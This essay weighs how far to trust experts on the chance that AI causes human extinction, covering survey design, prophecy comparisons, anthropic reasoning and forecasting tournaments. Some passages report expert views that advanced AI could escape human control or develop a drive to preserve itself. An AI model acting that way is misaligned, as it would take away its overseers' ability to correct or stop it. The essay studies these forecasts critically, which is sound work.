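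Suppose an astronomer who has never looked into astrology would sign a statement against it with a probability of 95% if horoscopes are worthless and 90% if there is something in them. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so her signature should hardly affect anyone's credence. A psychologist who has tested whether astrologers can match birth charts to personalities might sign with a probability of 95% in the first case and 10% in the second, for a ratio of 9.5. It would take 42 signatures like the astronomer's to outweigh his, even if the signers decided independently.

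The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended scientists who had condemned Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* (1950) without properly investigating it. The book claimed that ancient myths record upheavals of the solar system. Polanyi argued that trained scientists have a tacit sense of what is plausible, built up through their whole discipline's practice, and would waste their careers if they examined every strange theory. As Brown reports, Kidd answers that the public can't inspect this tacit sense and still has to decide whether to trust the people who have it. For Feyerabend, scientists have to earn that trust by acting with integrity, which includes looking into a subject before condemning it.

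Polanyi's defence is strongest where people have corrected their sense of what is plausible through practice. An astronomer's sense of what planets can do rests on centuries of predictions, many of which failed. The AI researchers who signed the 2023 extinction statement also have a trained sense of their subject, and they knew far more about AI than the Nobel winners knew about astrology. But they developed that sense by building systems, where failed experiments soon reveal their mistakes, and no experiment has ever corrected anyone's sense of how probable extinction is.

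Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent signatories, attributes the difference between AI optimists and pessimists mainly to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". If temperament partly decides who signs, some people would have signed whether or not the danger was real. The signatures still show that many people who build AI take the possibility of danger seriously, which is a good reason to read their arguments but a weaker reason to accept their conclusion without reading them.

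### Which replies work when nobody can check

Scientific predictions, unlike most religious promises, come true for believers and unbelievers alike. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a student of philosophy and religious studies, cites an assessment of 17 climate model projections made between 1970 and 2000. All 17 correctly projected warming, which even people who reject climate science can measure, and 10 were consistent with the amount that followed.

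Scientists can also check each other. Brown takes up the sociologist Bruno Latour's point that anyone with a library card, some cleverness and enough motivation can dispute an interpretation of a text, but a critic who finds no flaw in a laboratory's equipment eventually needs a better laboratory to dispute its result. This shuts out nearly all laypeople, which supports Feyerabend's complaint about a closed profession. But a rival team with its own equipment can expose a mistake without the first team's permission, whereas someone who doubts a prophet's vision cannot repeat it.

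Finally, scientific institutions can reward people for correcting their elders, whereas churches have often punished them. How well this works varies. Feyerabend describes how physicists up to the 1950s defended one interpretation of quantum theory with a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann. When objections became hard to answer, somebody would end the discussion by saying that von Neumann had shown the alternative to be impossible. This deference delayed the correction but did not prevent it. The proof was in print for anyone to examine, and in 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a theory of the kind it was supposed to rule out. Similarly, scientists accepted many bad results that other researchers could not reproduce, but it was also scientists who discovered the problem and built careers on reporting it.

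All three replies depend on someone being able to demonstrate an error, so they apply to some AI forecasts much better than to others. If a researcher predicts that a system will pass a named test by next summer, enthusiasts and sceptics will see the same result, and outsiders can rerun the test if the company gives them access. A critic can at least check the mathematics in the calculation of whether AI research will speed itself up, dispute the estimates of r and earn a reputation by finding a mistake.

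The replies to the comparison with religion mostly fail for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Scientists have no successful predictions of this kind to point to, and no laboratory can repeat the event. A critic may win respect for finding a gap in the argument, but nobody can become famous by proving that the right figure was 1% rather than 10%. A scientist who announces such a figure is like a priest in that no observation can prove her wrong. But she does not claim revelation, anyone can examine her reasons, and colleagues of equal standing publicly reject her conclusion.

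Latour's contrast also applies to the last step of the argument, from loss of control to extinction. No laboratory result supports this step, so critics don't need a laboratory to dispute it. It is closer to the kind of argument that a careful reader can examine using a library. Feyerabend's advice to judge for oneself, though bad for particle physics, is fairly good for this step because the experts' usual advantages matter least here.

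### AI forecasts as prophecy

In a 2008 article, *Apocalyptic AI*, which *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* quotes at length, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared the content of AI forecasts with prophecy. Early Jewish and Christian writers who felt alienated from their world expected God to end history, create a new world and resurrect people in glorified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in popular science books on robotics and AI. These writers expect people to upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise with perfect virtual bodies, and they rely on evolution instead of God to guarantee it. In an overview of apocalyptic stories, the Social Science Research Council similarly compares the heavenly kingdom at the end of the religious versions with the advanced society without scarcity at the end of the technological ones.

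Ray Kurzweil's forecast that humans and machines will merge fits the pattern closely. He starts from the steady improvement of computer chips, but Fisher and Severini show that he extends the trend back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a future in which intelligence fills the universe. He calls the merger our "destiny". When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Many of his critics have accused him of making a religious argument.

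Other forecasters are more careful, but Fisher and Severini think some of them have inherited Kurzweil's assumptions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts to estimate when machines would match humans. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and the response rate in the more recent survey was 31%. If the people at those conferences already shared Kurzweil's outlook, the surveys presented that outlook as expert opinion. Fisher and Severini conclude that arguments for an inevitable transformation rest on something closer to a "faith in technology" than to science. They give a plausible account of how Kurzweil could have influenced the survey answers, but they do not measure how much he did.

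Sceptics also make large assumptions about history. Theodore Modis, a long-standing opponent of Kurzweil, holds that growth under competition always levels off. In 2005 he fitted a curve that levels off to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

Geraci's comparison fits promises of paradise better than warnings of extinction, since the 2023 statement offers no new world and no salvation. The same people sometimes make both. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the statement, and Fisher and Severini quote him predicting an "unimaginably great" future two years earlier. In *AGI Is Sacred*, the economist Robin Hanson sees religious feeling in how people treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across a wide range of tasks. He compares this to the way Christians raised the stakes in their idea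 of God. His own default forecast is that competing organisations will build many specialised systems, which will improve at roughly the rates of the past seventy years.

In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) imagines a stranger who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. If people have prepared, they will enjoy heaven on earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy, but if they haven't, they will die or suffer worse. Briggs thinks most arguments for investing heavily in AI safety have this form. People have made many such claims, and all have been wrong so far, so he gives these arguments almost no weight. Surveys of experts in the community that makes the claim would not change his mind much, because deferring to such people would have misled him in the past.

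*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* challenges the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 0.1% for climate change. The student replies that AI researchers resemble evangelical preachers more than they resemble climate scientists, because they have no concrete data and a long record of failed predictions. The evidence for that record includes a 1973 British review that reported widespread disappointment among AI researchers, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which ended in 1992 after the government had spent $850 million.

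These failures are weak evidence about warnings of catastrophe, because the researchers expected too much of AI too soon and nobody was forecasting the end of the world. In the discussion below the essay, one reader listed later cases in which forecasters had expected too little, such as a computer's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The student accepted that these cases made AI risk somewhat more credible. Another reader objected that the comparison with climate science was uneven. Climate scientists have been right about warming, and some AI researchers have been right about the speed of progress, but neither group has yet seen an apocalypse that it predicted. The objection is sound, because the essay judges climate scientists by their intermediate predictions and should judge AI researchers the same way.

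### What failed prophecies can prove

The argument from past failures is stronger if it leaves religion out. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier fears that technology would destroy civilisation: nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation, and global warming. Civilisation is still here, so people seem to predict technological apocalypses more often than they happen.

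Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success after a run of failures. It assumes that every possible success rate is equally likely at the start, so after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next prophecy comes true is 1/(n + 2). After 200 failed religious prophecies, that chance would be about 0.5%. After Palladium's four technological ones, it is 1 in 6, or about 17%, which is higher than Ord's figure for AI. The starting assumption inflates the result when there are few cases, and the prophecies about nuclear war and global warming could still come true, so they have not really failed. The calculation mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class.

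Readers of Briggs proposed other classes. A physicist who warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming would have been right, and so would a doctor who warned in January 2020 that a new disease might kill millions. An Aztec scout who reported strangers in giant boats in 1519 was describing people who would end his civilisation. The readers chose these cases because they already knew the outcomes, and none of the cases ended in human extinction. Briggs replied that he meant a narrower class of claims, that a godlike being is coming and everything depends on preparing for it, but neither side can show that its class is the right one.

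#### Does likeness to prophecy count against a forecast?

Critics of the comparison say that a claim's form has no bearing on whether it is true. In *Science as Attire*, Yudkowsky noticed people who could accept an AI that runs a small company but dismissed a vastly superhuman one as pseudoscience. They dismissed it because it reminded them of apocalyptic literature, not because they had a theory of intelligence that ruled it out. Briggs himself came to think well of another explanation, that the danger may be real but so strange that people fall back on a familiar story to describe it.

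The likeness does matter to someone who is deferring. In the earlier example, the careful expert's warning raised a reader's credence in a catastrophe from 5% to 50% because he would give a false alarm only 5% of the time. If she learns that stories about the end of the world attract people so strongly that experts like him would give a false alarm half the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, and his warning raises her credence only to about 9%.

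However attractive the story is, this kind of discount can at most make the warning worthless as evidence, which would leave the reader at the 5% she started with. Going lower would take evidence that no catastrophe is coming, and the shape of the story provides none. A reader who has checked the calculation of r for herself also has no reason to trust it less because preachers have predicted sudden change. Briggs's comparison is therefore a fair reason to give less weight to expert surveys, but it does not justify giving almost no weight to the arguments, as he does.

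#### Could anyone have recorded a success?

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a response to Briggs, points out that nobody survives extinction to record it, so every extinction prophecy we can look back on will have failed, however good the prophets were. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this the anthropic shadow. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* applies similar reasoning to the comfort people take from past close calls.

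Suppose a catastrophe had probability P of happening in some past period, and that observers would exist today with probability Q if it had happened and with certainty if it had not. The chance that today's observers find the catastrophe in their past is then PQ/(PQ + 1 − P). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this chance is about 9%, so people who look back will usually see a safer history than the true risk would suggest.

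We may be wrong to conclude from this that we should raise our estimates of the risk, as one reader explained in the discussion of the post. Suppose many people each have a blue tile and flip a biased coin hundreds of times. If any heads come up, the tile may be painted red. People whose tiles stay blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. But anyone who has seen all their flips should estimate the bias by counting heads, because the colour of the tile adds no information. In the same way, once we know which catastrophes happened, we learn nothing more about how likely they were from the fact that we are alive.

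The post's author answered that people can see a red tile but cannot observe their own extinction. The reader asked why that difference should change the calculation, and the exchange ended without agreement. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, also rejects the claim that unobservable catastrophes bias the estimates we draw from history.

The dispute greatly affects how strongly the failed prophecies count as evidence. Suppose fifty preachers each announced a different date for human extinction, and each had an independent 10% chance of being right. Humanity's chance of surviving all fifty dates would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Our survival is therefore strong evidence that the preachers were much less reliable than that if the coin argument is correct, but no evidence about their reliability if the anthropic shadow hides their successes. The coin argument looks stronger, because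 a world with reliable prophets of doom is much less likely to have lasted until now.

Even if the coin argument is wrong, the shadow applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. Mass starvation, wars over resources and the collapse of society would have left many people alive to confirm the predictions on Palladium's list. The failure of those predictions is therefore ordinary evidence, and it should make us slower to believe anyone who offers only a conviction that the end is near. It is much weaker evidence against forecasters who also predict what AI systems will be able to do in two years, because those predictions can fail while people are still alive to notice.

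## Who counts as an expert on AI systems that do not yet exist

Many of the best-known warnings about advanced AI come from people who became known for other work, such as finding better ways to train neural networks or running a company. To judge how much weight such a reputation deserves, it helps to define an expert on a question as someone whose knowledge lets them answer it correctly more often than other people do. By this definition, people are experts only on particular questions. A heart surgeon knows better than her patients whether one of them needs a bypass, but she may be no better than they are at predicting what hospitals will look like in 2060.

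Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophe, but we can still ask whether a forecaster has had any chance to become good at it and whether the question falls within their field.

### Practice, feedback and trespassing

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposing views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, and Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the mistakes of confident people. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition becomes skilled only when the environment contains regular patterns and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can feel sure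 of themselves without having learned anything, and that professionals are often skilled at only some parts of their job.

Their test applies to intuition, not to calculations that other people can check. Forecasts of AI catastrophe involve some calculation but also depend on intuitive judgements, such as how hard it would be to regain control of an escaped system.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes a different problem in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). Trespassers are competent in one field and pass judgement in another, where they lack the evidence, the skills or both. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a remedy for colds and cancer. Trespassers often don't notice what they are missing, because they would need to know the other field to see it. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is very common, because many important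 questions draw on several fields, and he recommends more modesty.

Whether AI will cause human extinction is a question of this mixed kind. The answer depends on what AI systems will be able to do, how companies and armies will use them, whether governments will step in, and how many people could survive a threat such as an engineered virus. When Pauling made claims about vitamin C, he was trespassing on a field whose researchers could test them in trials. No field has tested claims about extinction from AI, so everyone who estimates its probability is trespassing, and there are no experts on the question to consult instead.

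### What each group is in a position to know

Machine-learning researchers get prompt feedback on their experiments but much less practice at long-range forecasting. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, so the typical respondent had probably never been able to check a ten-year forecast of their own. As a group, they gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics within 27 years. Three years after the survey, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that people were already using AI to answer problems that had been open for decades, although the survey's own example was the famously hard Millennium Prize problems. Grace and colleagues call their respondents "experts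 in AI research, not AI forecasting". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

AI safety researchers study how AI systems might escape human control or pursue goals that nobody intended. They know the arguments for catastrophe well and get feedback from experiments on how current systems misbehave, but no experiment measures how often such misbehaviour would end in disaster. Self-selection is also a serious problem. If only people who already fear AI become safety researchers, nearly all safety researchers will fear it, even if they have learned nothing from their work about the size of the danger. Their salaries also depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

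Employees of the leading AI companies can see new systems before outsiders do, and some give very high estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, puts the chance within the next decade above 10%, the L.A. Times reports. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the companies, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to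 agree and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers they should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading laboratories. The difference may come from inside information, or from self-selection, since someone who expects explosive growth has more reason to join a laboratory that might produce it. The two groups were closer on whether to worry, and 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

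Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments, have had the kind of practice that Kahneman and Klein ask for. But tournaments mostly use questions that resolve fairly soon, and forecasters who predict against dramatic change on such questions are usually right. That habit could mislead them about something new. Most superforecasters also lack technical knowledge of AI, which seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Much of the gap may therefore have come from different expectations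 about what AI would soon be able to do, and technical experts can help with that question.

Economists and historians of technology know how long earlier inventions took to change society and what slowed them down. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, the world has to double its research effort in that time to keep progress at the same pace. These figures come from a period in which humans did the research, and the two sides disagree about whether they will still apply once machines do it. Some economists are cautious for this reason. Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years. Fisher and Severini also criticise academics in the humanities and social sciences for dismissing long-range questions about technology, especially when people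 in the tech industry raise them. As a result, many confident forecasts have not had the scrutiny that historians could have given them.

Someone who needs a forecast can split it into parts and ask the people who have had the best chance to learn about each one. Laboratory staff are well placed to predict what the next system will do, and superforecasters are well placed to estimate how often ambitious plans run late. Economists know how quickly firms adopt new technology. None of these groups has had any practice in forecasting whether a loss of control over AI would lead to extinction.

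### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. All three have spent decades on the same technology and have read much of the same research.

Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could end humanity. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* reports that Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that dangerous models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun believes the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. A reader who wants to defer to the most distinguished researchers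 therefore gets opposite answers and cannot use credentials to choose between them.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post, considers how much weight the opinions of three such pioneers deserve. In their favour, all three worked on neural networks when most of the field preferred systems that follow explicit logical rules. They persisted through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, and their long-range technical bet proved right. The post also gives reasons to discount this success. They chose neural networks because these resemble the brain, but the post suggests that the networks probably succeed for other reasons. The three also did not foresee how fast AI would progress in recent years, and they know less about the details of the newest models than the people who build them. The post concludes that the field has no real experts of the kind that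 physicists were on the atomic bomb. It would give each of the three more weight than most other sources, but less than a leading expert deserves on most other questions.

That seems about right, but the winning bet does little to settle the disagreement, because all three men made it. If it shows good judgement about AI, it supports LeCun's reassurance as much as Hinton's alarm.

LeCun's and Hinton's interests don't settle which of them to trust either, because someone with a stake in AI may still be right and someone without one may still be guessing. A critic can suggest a motive for LeCun's optimism, since he became head of AI research at Facebook in 2013, while Hinton left Google in the month he signed the extinction statement.

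In October 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady et al., 2025) quoted Hinton as putting the chance of extinction at 10–20% within three decades, or roughly 3.5–7% per decade if spread evenly. In September 2026, he told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem "an unreasonable estimate", so his figure appears to have risen. But he also acknowledged that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times reports, so the higher figure may reflect greater worry but is not a new measurement.

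### Is the dispute really about technology?

Fisher and Severini's main argument is that people who share so much technical knowledge and still disagree may be disagreeing about something else. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak version. Strong transformationalists, such as Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts and get different answers. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts are not worth making or cannot mean much.

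On this account, a person's position depends on how they answer three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead predictions about technology make sense, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. Fisher and Severini argue that science cannot prove any answer to these questions, and that people answer them with metaphors and beliefs about history. They also think the transformationalists' position is harder to defend, because it needs a favourable answer to all three. A reader who was 80% sure of each favourable answer should be only about 51% sure of all three, if the answers were independent.

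Someone worried about catastrophe has less to prove than this suggests. A machine that can design a deadly virus is dangerous even if the philosopher John Searle was right that intelligence arises only from biology. Innovation also only has to last long enough to produce a dangerous system, and it doesn't have to accelerate indefinitely.

Technical knowledge also narrows the range of believable answers. Fisher and Severini accept that disputes about resources, and about whether current methods will keep improving as companies scale them up, are highly technical, and that the public is justified in deferring to experts on them. Their question about accelerating innovation overlaps with these disputes. In their account, progress takes off if innovations multiply faster than the obstacles to further progress, and stagnates if the obstacles multiply faster. Within AI research, asking which will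 multiply faster is close to asking whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The available estimates of r are rough, but they already make a value of 0.1 or 5 hard to defend, which no general view of history could do.

Fisher and Severini want philosophers, historians of technology and political theorists to join the debate because long-range forecasts depend so much on non-technical assumptions. Their argument is therefore stronger for longer-range forecasts. Scholars from these fields would help find hidden assumptions, but nothing suggests that they would forecast any better.

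### The AI Impacts surveys

With so few individuals to rely on, people often turn to surveys. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the most recent results only in September 2026.

For the 2024 edition of its survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, which now publish less in those venues.

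AI Impacts asked survey respondents in two ways when human-level AI would arrive. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in each edition of the survey, respondents expected full automation of labor to become feasible decades later than high-level machine intelligence.

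| Edition | Responses | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although the question was only whether the machines could do the work.

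A much smaller change in the question also had a large effect. In 2023, some respondents named the years in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their 50% date was 17 years away. Others gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% date 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups. The researchers evidently had no settled date in mind, which is a good reason not to treat 2047 or 2042 as something the field knows.

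All four editions used nearly the same questions, so changes over time are more informative than any single date. The date for all tasks moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers became convinced that AI was progressing faster than they had expected, but that doesn't show their new dates are correct.

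The most quoted question is about the chance that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio reports that in 2024 the mean answer to the general version was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more people choose 10%, and its doubling does not necessarily mean that researchers became twice as worried. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents had already given at least 10%, depending on the question.

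#### How much could self-selection distort the results?

With a 10% response rate, if 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%, depending on what those who did not answer think.

One of the surveys that Bostrom relied on in *Superintelligence* shows how much uneven response rates can distort an average. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Of the participants in AGI conferences that the two had hosted, 65% responded, and they gave an average chance of 24% that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Of the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, 10% responded, and their average was 6%. The published average for all respondents was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people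 invited instead of the number who answered would reduce it to about 12%.

AI Impacts has worked harder to avoid this. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, lead researcher Katja Grace explains that in 2023 the team wrote to every author it could reach, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid respondents. The response rate was 15%, and about 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The median risk was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

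That last result is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the 5% figure by responding at higher rates. But it makes the figure less useful to someone who wants to defer to experts. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as the whole sample, the number probably doesn't come from expert knowledge. It may be what educated people tend to say when asked for the probability of something alarming that they can't rule out.

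### Why experts disagree

Field tried to find out what explains the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and 111 (10%) replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a safety fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents said how well they knew various technical terms and rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

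Field found two clusters of belief. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the risks of catastrophe. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted more caution. The clusters are fairly loose, because Field counts correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. Many respondents probably held a mixture of both views. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

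The professional groups gave quite different answers. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the safety researchers' average for each of the nine statements is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Those seven had joined a field devoted to these risks, and most came from one programme, so their answers are weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think.

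The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 2% knew as little about logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Field infers that many experts are sceptical partly because they haven't encountered the arguments, and that clearer explanations would help.

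Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, rather than result from it. A researcher who finds the whole idea implausible has little reason to read about it, just as an astronomer may know fewer astrological terms than an astrologer does. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could teach the concepts to a random half of a group of sceptics and see whether that half became more worried. Field gave respondents randomly chosen passages about AI to read, but a brief passage is a weak test of the effect of real familiarity.

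One difference between the groups suggests that experts disagree about more than history. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 on the statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, while academics averaged 2.40. This statement is largely technical, and the success or failure of future systems will provide evidence about it. Someone who expects current methods to stall may be calm about the coming decade, whatever their view of human nature or the course of history.

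### What a survey median can tell a non-expert

A survey can show that some researchers hold a view, even if its respondents are self-selected. AI Impacts points out that people have often claimed or assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true. In the 2024 results, about 760 published researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power, which refutes the claim even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero.

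The median is much less useful as an estimate of the risk itself. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania notes that the quartiles in the 2024 survey were 1%, 10% and 25%, so even the middle half of the respondents differed by up to a factor of 25. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The median alone doesn't show this disagreement, because it would also be about 10% if nearly everyone had said 9% or 11%. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that need closer study.

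Researchers who see a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about other things. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents were also divided over which pace of development in the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

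A reader of Hanania raises another problem with using these numbers to decide policy. Some forecasters may give a low probability because they expect governments to regulate AI. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%. One thinks the risk would be 40% without new laws but expects governments to pass them, and the other thinks it is 10% whatever governments do. Only the first view gives governments a reason to pass the laws, and the survey doesn't show which view a researcher holds.

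## What past accuracy can show about forecasts of rare or distant events

Some people have good forecasting records on questions other than AI catastrophe. Whether their skill carries over to questions that nobody can score depends partly on where it came from.

### From political experts to superforecasters

Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly better than well-read outsiders at forecasting the specialists' own subject. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field, while those who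 drew on many ideas and often doubted themselves did better.

Some forecasters were much better than average. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers for a four-year forecasting contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2011. Tetlock and Mellers put the top 2% of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams, and won the contest easily. Whether the superforecasters also beat the government's own intelligence analysts is disputed. Tetlock concluded from interviews that a forecaster's habits of mind, such as readiness to change an opinion when the facts change, matter more than expertise in the subject.

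Superforecasters built their records on a narrow kind of question. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the example of whether a country will enter a recession in the next year. Specialists write such questions so that everyone will agree on the answer. The paper warns that the accuracy seen in tournaments depends on these clear-cut questions, and that real problems are messier. Most of the questions were also about political or economic events no more than two years away.

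### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to lead, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to compare superforecasters with specialists on much harder questions. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and other subjects. Some questions would resolve within two years and others not until 2100.

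In four stages, the participants made forecasts, joined teams, argued with one another and revised their answers. The organisers offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because they could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the overall results. The median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, breaks down the AI forecasts:

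| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

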